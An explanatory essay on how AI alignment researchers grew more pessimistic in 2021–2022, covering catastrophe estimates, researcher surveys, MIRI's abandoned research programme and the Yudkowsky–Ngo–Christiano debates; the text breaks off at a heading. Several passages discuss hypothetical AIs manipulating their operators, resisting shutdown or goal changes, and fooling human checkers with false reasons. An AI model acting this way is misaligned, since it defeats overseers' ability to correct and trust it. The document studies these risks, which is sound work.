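# The rise in pessimism among AI alignment researchers, 2021–2022

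## What a catastrophe estimate measures, and where estimates stood in early 2021

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the developers. In 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, several people in the field said publicly that they thought failure was more likely than they had previously believed or admitted. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021) put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to above 10%. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced odds of human survival that TIME (2023) later reported as 0%. Two months later, he published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe.

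A catastrophe estimate, informally a "p(doom)", is a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. People who give one usually acknowledge that it is a judgement. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, including futures where people survive but no longer decide anything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. For a later survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI more narrowly, as systems better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

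The people involved worked at a few organisations, and many of them knew one another. MIRI is a small American nonprofit that Yudkowsky and two others set up in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By its own account, it turned to alignment in about 2003, after Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI 2024). Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Carlsmith worked, funded much of the field's research and also employed researchers. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research, in 2021. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco were building some of the most advanced AI systems of the time, and each had a safety team. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on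 the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical posts with a narrower membership.

### The parts of an estimate

A catastrophe estimate means little until its owner has said which event it covers, by what date, and on what assumptions about the rest of the world. For an estimate with a deadline, the arithmetic is:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe given AGI)

This leaves out disasters from AI that falls short of AGI. It also assumes that any catastrophe would follow AGI soon enough to happen before the deadline. Both simplifications are common in the debate, and neither distorts the estimate much as long as the deadline is not too near.

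Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed his book *The Precipice* (2020) on episode 72 of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He estimated a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity would be created within the century and, if that happened, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%, his published estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years.

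The estimate also depends on the deadline. If Ord thought AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2050 (an invented number) and kept the same 20% for what happens afterwards, his estimate for 2050 would be 5%. If he were sure that AGI would arrive eventually, his estimate with no deadline would be 20%. He could therefore report 5%, 10% or 20% without changing his beliefs, and a reader who saw the three numbers attributed to three different people would think those people disagreed.

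Estimates also differ in which events they count. Ord told his interviewers that he was not claiming AI would drive humanity extinct. He also counts it as an existential catastrophe if a badly aligned system keeps people alive because it finds them interesting. His figure for extinction alone would therefore be lower. Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power over people because of problems with their objectives.

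People used "pessimism" for three separate claims: that catastrophe had become more probable, that alignment was a harder technical problem than it had looked, and that AGI would arrive sooner. A harder alignment problem raises the chance of catastrophe given AGI only if nothing else would prevent it, such as governments refusing to let anyone run the dangerous system. An earlier arrival date raises every estimate that has a deadline. If Ord had moved his chance of AGI this century from 50% to 75%, his 10% estimate would have become 15% even if his view of alignment had not changed. Earlier arrival raises an estimate without a deadline only for someone who believes the lost years would have been used to make AGI safe. Several researchers held one of these three views without the other two.

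### Estimates before the public statements

Ord had much less evidence for his 20% than for his 50%. He based the 50% on the opinion of AI researchers. In an extract from the book, published in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, he cites a 2016 survey whose respondents on average gave even odds that by 2061 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the 20%, he argued that nobody is entitled to start by assuming near-certain safety, and then pointed to the people working on alignment, who in his words "are finding it extremely difficult" and were not especially hopeful. The 20% therefore partly reflects how hopeful alignment researchers were, and it would have to rise if they became less hopeful. He also told 80,000 Hours that someone who put the risk at 2% would not be far from him, since in so uncertain a field a little evidence can change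 a person's estimate by a factor of five, and by that standard a move from 5% to 10% is small.

Other published estimates varied widely. By May 2020, the AI entries in Michael Aird's public database of such estimates ranged from 0.05% to 50%. Aird warned that most of them did not describe quite the same event or deadline, and that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. The estimates therefore carry less information than the same number of independent ones would.

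Surveys of AI experts at large had mostly produced single-digit percentages. Aird's database includes two such results, both 5%. One, from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, was for extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The other, published in 2017, was for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI. Scott Alexander (2021), in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, recalled an older survey by Müller and Bostrom in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave around 20% and ordinary technical researchers around 7%. He also noted that people who think the whole question is stupid may never respond to such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer a later survey of this type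 after reading the questions, because he thought many of them presupposed the outlook of an "AI-doomer".

#### The survey of August 2020

Specialists in AI safety were no closer to agreement than the experts at large. In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They published an abbreviated version of the results in June 2021. For the main questions, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided their probability for which kind it was among five scenarios and a catch-all.

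In one scenario, called "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two more came from an essay by Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity slowly loses control of the future. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse.

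The median estimates were similar across the five scenarios, between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual respondents disagreed widely, however. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues compared this spread with total polarisation, in which respondents would split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The average distance from the mean would then have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, roughly a third to two thirds of that. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

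The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control. By that estimate, completely solving alignment would remove about half of the danger from AI. The rest would come from war, misuse and scenarios that nobody had yet written up.

The organisers also asked the same 75 people, in one sitting, for plain catastrophe estimates, and the medians differed by up to a factor of five depending on the deadline and conditions. For an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, the median was 10% and the mean 23%. For one within the next fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32% when respondents were asked to suppose that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the movements that supplied much of the field's staff and money, put no further work or investment into the problem.

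#### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Respondents to the second survey were more pessimistic. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran it from 3 to 26 May 2021 and posted the answers on 1 June. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) estimated that the questions had reached about 117 people. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them replied, about 38%.

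Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The first was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Answering the first question therefore means comparing the actual future with one in which civilisation makes an enormous research effort, which Bensinger suggested imagining as ten thousand top researchers working for two hundred years. Neither question set a date by which the loss had to occur.

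The mean was about 30% and the median 20% on the first question, and about 40% and 30% on the second. Among the answers that Bensinger quoted, the lowest pair was about 2% on both questions and the highest was 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave the lowest pair also put the probability of humanity ever achieving AGI at about 94%, so doubt about AGI explains little of their low estimates. Dividing 2% by 94% gives a chance of catastrophe given AGI of roughly 2%, compared with Ord's 20% and near certainty at the high end of the survey.

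Employers differed too, as the answers to the second question show:

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI staff | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone who named no employer | 45% | 35% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so the figures in its row are uncertain. Excluding them lowers the overall mean only from about 40% to about 35%, although a few of the respondents who gave no employer may also have worked there. Still, the gap between MIRI and everyone else was very large, and it existed almost a year before Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement.

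The respondents' comments help explain their numbers. One answered 20% and 90%, on the view that technical research is necessary but that avoiding catastrophe takes much else. The first answer alone would have made this person look optimistic. Another answered 50% to the second question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the narrower reading they found most plausible. A third was unsure whether to count a future that was far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, and chose a compromise figure.

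Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30%, while those of August 2020 had given 10%. In principle the earlier survey should have drawn the higher estimates, because its question included war and misuse and Bensinger's second question did not. Other differences between the surveys may help explain the gap. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one, which also went to more governance organisations. The earlier survey had a fixed list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal, while Bensinger let respondents enter any number. He acknowledged that respondents might have wanted to please a questioner they knew to be worried, or might have been influenced by a forum discussion in which he had just argued for high risk. His phrase "drastically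 less than it could have been" also sounds milder than the earlier survey's "existential catastrophe".

Nobody has separated these effects. Together they were enough to triple a median within nine months, in overlapping groups of people, with no sign that any individual had changed their mind. Comparing averages across surveys is therefore a poor way to detect a rise in pessimism, and asking the same person the same question twice gives better evidence.

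Safety researchers may have been growing less worried before 2021. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. In his own survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger took this partly as a sign that the field had shifted since 2017 and partly as a mark against his original claim. In the August 2020 survey, 69% of the specialists who replied said that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This was the scenario most people associated with Bostrom's book, a sudden takeover by a single system. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents may only have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

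## How MIRI lost confidence in its own research, 2017 to 2021

In November 2018, MIRI's leaders were hopeful about their own research. By December 2020 they had given up on their main programme, and in September 2021 Yudkowsky told a group of invitees that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

### What MIRI was trying to do

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the problems: how a reasoner should model a world that contains itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and what grounds it could have for trusting a successor more intelligent than itself.

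Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of answering these questions "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) defined this as enabling people to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The answers would not have told anyone how to build a safe AGI. One of Soares's examples of deconfusion was logical induction, MIRI's method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. No working engineer needed it, but a few years earlier MIRI's researchers could not have written down a theory of how to do this, even in principle.

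In 2017, MIRI began a second programme, which became its main focus. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. Soares worried that gradient descent could produce a very capable system with goals that nobody had chosen, much as evolution selected genes for reproduction but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but produced systems that people could understand and direct. Speed and efficiency mattered less, and Soares did not expect the new algorithms to classify images any time soon.

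Soares used the history of electromagnetism to explain what success would look like. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with correct intuitions that he could not formalise, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI was at Faraday's stage. It hoped to develop a theory of optimisation clear enough to hand to AI developers, in time for them to use it in the first AGI.

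MIRI kept most of this work to itself. Soares feared that a good theory of optimisation might also help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody would publish their ideas. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and judge new researchers, reduce criticism from outside, and leave donors with less evidence to judge it by. He was still optimistic, writing that it was "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI, and that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon.

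### "Largely failed"

A year later, in December 2019, MIRI was still reporting "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

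MIRI stopped the work partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, the arrival of AGI, and that a project too slow to meet it should make way for one that might. Although MIRI's research leaders had lost hope in their own approach, the same update described them as still "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals from other groups.

Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the programme, and the rest moved to new experiments. MIRI considered taking in a wider range of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or continuing some of the 2017 ideas in another form. Money was not the immediate constraint, because MIRI had raised more than $6 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. It decided against a winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. In a later discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI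 employee gave the personal opinion that a many-person research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

### The interventions put to Yudkowsky

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky spent an afternoon answering questions in an online chat room. The software hid the other participants' names from him and from MIRI so they could speak candidly. MIRI (2021) posted an edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

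One participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He said he did not know. He thought the first group able to build AGI would have between three months and two years before another group caught up, and that nobody could align a sufficiently powerful system in that time. He expected DeepMind to get there first. DeepMind might refrain from running its system at a dangerous scale, and so might the next company, but he thought that within a few years the technology would reach hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and someone would run it at that scale. When a participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical at any level of cooperation humanity was remotely likely to reach.

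Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about frightening the public. He thought it might delay AGI by between three months and two years, after which governments might decide that they had to build it before their rivals did. A participant suggested that a lack of public support had slowed research on the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public had been hostile to good and bad uses alike and had driven the research to other countries, so the case was a poor model for directing public fear towards a chosen goal.

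Participants proposed several ways to keep AI under human supervision. One suggested using it only on well-defined tasks, with people approving each action only when they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be safe, but he thought an AI so limited could not stop the next group from building a dangerous one. His standard example of an AI that could was one that designs "nanosystems", or molecular-scale machines, and he did not believe people could check such designs by inspecting them. Another participant proposed giving the human checkers AI assistants and having them examine the reasons for a design. Yudkowsky replied that a hostile superintelligence could write convincing false reasons, so the checkers would need grounds for trusting it before they read anything. The participant then explained that people would develop the technology by methods they understood,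 using AI to speed up each step, rather than start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this would be decades slower than the reckless route, which someone else would take first.

One participant doubted that AI would learn to manipulate its makers, and expected designers to notice and correct the tendency early. Yudkowsky compared this to training a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. A much more capable version would work out the right answer from the rest of its arithmetic, and he thought a trained reluctance to manipulate people would break down in the same way.

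Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and the only invitee named in the transcript, proposed mathematical proof. Computers can check a proof quickly even when finding it is hard. He imagined hardware that would run an AI program only after verifying a proof that its behaviour stayed within safe limits, and he pointed to an early AI theorem prover that could prove 56% of the theorems in a large formal library. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would state. People can prove that the errors in a neural network's arithmetic stay small, but that doesn't show whether the system is trying to harm anyone. Omohundro replied that engineers can describe physical limits formally, for instance that a robot butler must not leave the house. Such limits work for a robot whose dangerous actions are easy to list, but they help much less with a system that designs new molecules or writes persuasive text. Omohundro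 said he was not yet sure how to constrain the use of language.

When asked about the growth of the safety field, Yudkowsky called most of its work "mostly fake or pointless or predictable" and thought that more money would produce more of the same. He made a few exceptions, including Christiano. He said Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was at least trying to have some, and that with ten more people like him "something might go right".

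Most of these rejections depend on the requirement that a proposal produce an AI strong enough to stop every other project before a competitor catches up, so they are not independent reasons for despair. A reader who thinks that governments could hold competitors back, or that several years of delay would be valuable in themselves, has grounds to reconsider most of them together. Yudkowsky was not entirely consistent about delay. During the chat, he asked what a delay was for "if we all die at the end". In a preface he added after a colleague warned that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, he wrote that a world that ends a year later is still better than one that ends immediately.

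He still hoped for what he called a miracle, meaning that some part of his picture of the situation would turn out to be wrong in humanity's favour. He thought people could prepare for one without knowing what it would be. He wanted AI companies to let researchers work in small, closed groups and earn promotion for unpublished results, because he believed each publication shortened the time remaining before AGI. Even if someone found a way to align AGI, he thought, a project would need to work for many months without leaks to make use of it. He was interested in trying to work this way with about five people he trusted, perhaps at DeepMind or at Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation. He believed that no group anywhere was yet capable of it.

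### What MIRI believed and when it said so

The record up to the chat shows that MIRI changed its mind and then disclosed the change more slowly. It lost faith in the 2017 programme largely during 2020, while many of the researchers were living together in rural quarantine groups, and announced this before the end of the year. The blog post used the words "largely failed". Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave subscribers a milder version, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale the work back and look for new approaches.

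Much of what MIRI did next was disclose views it already held. Its 2024 account of its history lists writing up "many of our background views" among its main activities in 2021 and 2022, alongside searching for better plans, talking with other researchers and continuing some support for both older programmes. The account illustrates MIRI's outlook with Yudkowsky's remark that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and dates it to late 2021. He had made the remark to the invitees in early September, about two months before the public could read it. The five MIRI employees who identified themselves in Bensinger's survey had already given a mean of 80% in May.

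Yudkowsky gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the chat, and the December 2020 update doesn't contain one either, so it is unclear from the two documents whether he became more pessimistic between them or only more outspoken. But MIRI's hope for a technical solution kept falling after 2022, and MIRI said in 2024 that this was one reason it turned to policy.

### From one failure to a general conclusion

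Soares named three possible causes of the failure: poor execution by MIRI, a flawed theory, and the difficulty of the subject. Only the last would be direct evidence against other people's attempts, since others could execute better or use a different theory. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not examine it to decide among the three.

How much the failure should change someone's mind also depends on how likely they had thought success was. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that researchers can solve alignment in time. If they thought MIRI's programme had a 50% chance of working if alignment could be solved in time (an invented number, like the next one), its failure raises the probability that alignment can't be solved in time from 50% to 67%. If they thought it had only a 5% chance, that probability rises to 51%. Soares and Yudkowsky had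 believed in the programme, so its failure gave them much more reason for pessimism than it gave someone who had never expected it to work.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) objected that Yudkowsky's confidence about the difficulty of alignment rested largely on his own experience of working on it. Christiano argued that society had spent very little effort on the problem in total. He also thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure on alignment showed little about how hard alignment was. He made the same point about MIRI's unsuccessful search for a formula for corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. He concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, though he allowed that it might be very hard, and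 that people might fail even if it were easy.

MIRI's best answer is the argument about speed that Soares made in 2020, that the amount of effort so far matters less than whether the right kind of work will get done before AGI arrives. MIRI added in 2024 that most of the field was either working on something other than the core difficulties or assuming them away. Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, that relatively few researchers focus effectively on the most relevant problems, and that nobody chose alignment because it seemed solvable, as scientists often choose their problems. If few people are doing useful work, little can be learned from their failures, but a solution in time is also less likely.

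The argument that the research was too slow depends on how much time remained. In a passage prefacing the published chat, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. Much of that probability could fall decades after 2021, and he wrote that a group might reach the brink of AGI in two years, or in ten or twenty. The argument is much stronger if only two years remained than if twenty did.

The argument about speed also assumes that past progress is a guide to future progress, which is doubtful for conceptual research. A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 account guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and noted that physicists searched for the ether for decades before Einstein made it unnecessary. Soares had similarly written in 2018 that conceptual advances often come from small groups and spread quickly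 once the concepts are clear. But he also thought that some confusions have to be resolved before others, which would limit how much adding people could speed up the work. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the field of 2021 would finish in time, but a weaker reason to think that a larger and more varied field would also fail. Yudkowsky's remark about ten more Christianos suggests that he too saw some room for such a field to succeed.

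## The debates of late 2021 on alignment difficulty and the speed of progress

In September 2021, the month of the chat on AGI interventions, Yudkowsky also began a much longer argument with researchers who thought alignment was easier than he did. They debated by text in Discord channels that MIRI had opened, while invited spectators read along and sometimes commented. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and March 2022 as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky's main opponents were Richard Ngo, who moved to OpenAI at about this time, and Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute took part in some of the debates. Nate Soares moderated the sessions with Ngo.

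MIRI edited the transcripts only lightly, so that readers could see the arguments much as they had happened. Its editors fixed typos, reordered some messages and withheld the names of people who asked not to appear. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), came out on 2 March 2022 and invited readers to question the main participants.

Yudkowsky opened the first session, on 5 September, by saying that alignment was extremely difficult, that some people seemed to disagree, and that he hoped to settle the matter that day. He and Ngo were still debating on 4 October. In a preface, he asked readers not to call anything he had said his "main" argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's doubts and would have said different things to someone else.

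### Whether an AI that could save the world has to be dangerous

Yudkowsky expected that AGI would spread, soon after it was first built, to groups that would run it recklessly. He argued that somebody would have to use the first AGI to prevent that, in what he called a "pivotal act". His usual example was to have it build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this and used the example to show how much power the AI would need. The act he had in mind would be easier to align an AI for, but just as politically unacceptable.

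In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested having AIs make progress on alignment faster than people can, as a gentler pivotal act. He agreed that people would struggle to align arbitrarily capable AI, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the research by the time it mattered. Yudkowsky thought this plan was more dangerous than nanotechnology, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he wanted to keep a superintelligence away from both.

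In his answer, Ngo distinguished understanding the world from pursuing goals in it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Ngo thought humans were a misleading guide to how closely the two abilities are linked. Evolution had shaped humans to survive and compete, and every child has to learn about the world afresh because genes carry almost none of what parents have learned. Developers could train an AI on mathematics or science instead, and it might surpass people at research while remaining poor at long-term projects, for instance by losing track of its purpose after a week.

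Yudkowsky accepted most of this account of human evolution but not the conclusion. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Someone who knew exactly what they were doing could build it, he said, but the first system that ordinary training produced to drive red cars would drive blue cars too. In his view, proving theorems, doing research and manipulating people overlap in the same way, and anyone who doesn't know what these tasks involve will underestimate the overlap. Ngo replied that there is also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any creature that could see could also hear.

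Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a system might prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching hard, without becoming dangerous. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have dropped everything to pursue it. But he knew of no pivotal act that consisted of proofs, and he thought science was much harder to separate from dangerous abilities. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means looking for actions that will have particular effects. Ngo replied that such abilities come in degrees, and that analysing data from a particle collider requires far less of them than running a company. Yudkowsky granted that an AI would be safer if it studied only data it had no part in producing, but he still couldn't see how anyone would save the world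 with it.

#### The argument about plans

On 8 September Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to "consequentialism", by which Yudkowsky meant choosing actions by searching for those that lead to a given outcome, not the moral theory of the same name. Ngo asked whether an AI could write plans for people to carry out instead of acting on its own. Yudkowsky answered that this would make little difference, because the danger lay in the plan.

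Soares set out the reasoning in notes he circulated a few days later. He argued that a plan that saves the world must contain a long series of clever steps, since people would already have taken any short and obvious route. To succeed despite surprises, it must include ways to notice when events go off course and correct them. Its parts must also not undo one another. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange, and a plan full of such mistakes fails. A plan that meets these requirements drives events towards some target almost regardless of what gets in the way, but it can meet them whether the target is good or bad.

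Soares compared an AI's plan for overcoming obstacles to a laser that refocuses in fog and steers around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its goal are obstacles too, like the fog and the mirrors. Its developers therefore need a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference. Yudkowsky praised the analogy and said it showed why corrigibility works against powerful planning, rather than merely being unrelated to it.

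Ngo tried to separate making plans from acting on them. He imagined a system that works out what would succeed in a hypothetical situation, without choosing its words to bring about any outcome. Yudkowsky thought the idea coherent and conceded that such a system would be noticeably safer. But he doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and he pointed out that anyone could make it dangerous by describing the real world as the hypothetical situation. Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed nanosystems and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

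Yudkowsky said that people could align a superintelligence if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he expected them to run out of time before they learned what it would contain. When Ngo summarised him as saying that alignment methods "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky made him add "on our current trajectory", and wrote that humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving".

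#### How far the argument reaches

Soares guessed that the disagreement was mainly about how much people could achieve with AI that relies on shallow patterns. He expected that such systems would neither save nor destroy the world, and that the serious problems would come with a later shift to AI capable of laser-like planning. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him and that he might be surprised again. He thought Ngo saw the run of successes from the Go program AlphaGo to the protein-folding program AlphaFold as evidence that people would never need that kind of planning.

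The argument also depends on the premise that only a drastic act can prevent disaster. Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He suggested two milder acts: monitoring AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could cooperate without fear of being cheated, and using AI to demonstrate the danger persuasively enough that world leaders would hold back. Yudkowsky answered that countries don't behave that way, and that sufficiently persuasive arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation. The two then agreed to leave geopolitics aside because both knew more about cognition. In these sessions, they therefore discussed only briefly whether the world needs an AI to save it, and examined much more closely how dangerous such an AI would be.

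In a public discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce in their log, Ngo also doubted that "consequentialism" was a clear enough idea to support predictions about real AI systems. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can explain many events afterwards, and asked for impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He argued that people check whether planets move in ways that calculus describes, rather than expecting calculus to discover a planet. Ngo answered that physicists know exactly how to apply calculus to planets, so there is little room for confusion.

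Ngo's objection is a good argument against being confident in Yudkowsky's conclusion, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he couldn't convey the central idea, and that listeners would need homework exercises that he hadn't managed to invent. If a well-informed colleague can't check the key step after hours of discussion, other people have little reason to treat the conclusion as nearly certain.

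### Where Shah agreed and disagreed

Shah edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised research for people in the field, and in November 2021 he sent both men a draft account of their debate. He reduced the argument to four steps:

1. Developers will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either it destroys the world or someone uses it for a pivotal act first.
2. Either outcome takes plans with an enormous effect on the world, and the simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast consequences and search for routes around obstacles.
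3. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, which favours this kind of planning but doesn't determine what the plans are for. Most goals give a system reason to survive and gain power, so the expected result is extinction.
4. None of the proposed safety methods seems to prevent this.

Yudkowsky mainly objected to wording that made the conclusion sound unconditional, and asked Shah to write that people should expect catastrophe "by default". But one of his corrections made the account of his views more pessimistic. Shah had written that Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though unlikely, that limited AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky said it wasn't plausible at all, because any AI that did such powerful work would be dangerous however it did it.

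Shah agreed that this kind of planning is a major source of danger, that plans with a very large effect require it, and that developers will eventually build AI that does it. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky for three reasons. First, imperfect safety methods might keep working until AI is strong enough for a pivotal act. For example, an AI that only writes plans can cause extinction only with a plan so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realize what it will do. Second, the planning might serve a good enough goal without much work on alignment. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

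Shah claimed only that the first two were "non-trivially probable", but several modest chances of escape can together make catastrophe much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three had a 30% chance of preventing catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of catastrophe would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A person could therefore accept most of Yudkowsky's account of planning and still give a much lower catastrophe estimate. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a world that coordinates badly may also use its safety methods badly, which would raise the figure.

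Shah thought part of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would change. He expected its rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to serious planning, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky had argued about it since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as farming and industry had. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had counted against Hanson's view, because GPT-3 handled many subjects without a specialised design for each. He also admitted he was surprised that AI had improved a great deal without improving itself.

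Christiano had set out his view in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the rate Christiano used for ordinary growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. People who expect a fast takeoff think the economy will look fairly normal until an AI far beyond human ability appears.

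Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy and provide nearly as much military power. The most dangerous systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already radically changed, and where people were probably alarmed.

Gradual progress matters for safety because weaker systems could reveal problems while people can still survive them. Researchers could watch an AI deceive its operators, try a remedy and see whether it worked on the next model. Governments would see reasons to act, and AI could help with the research. If ability jumps instead, people may first encounter dangerous behaviour in a system already strong enough to defeat them, so they would have to foresee and solve the problem in advance.

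#### Why Yudkowsky expected jumps

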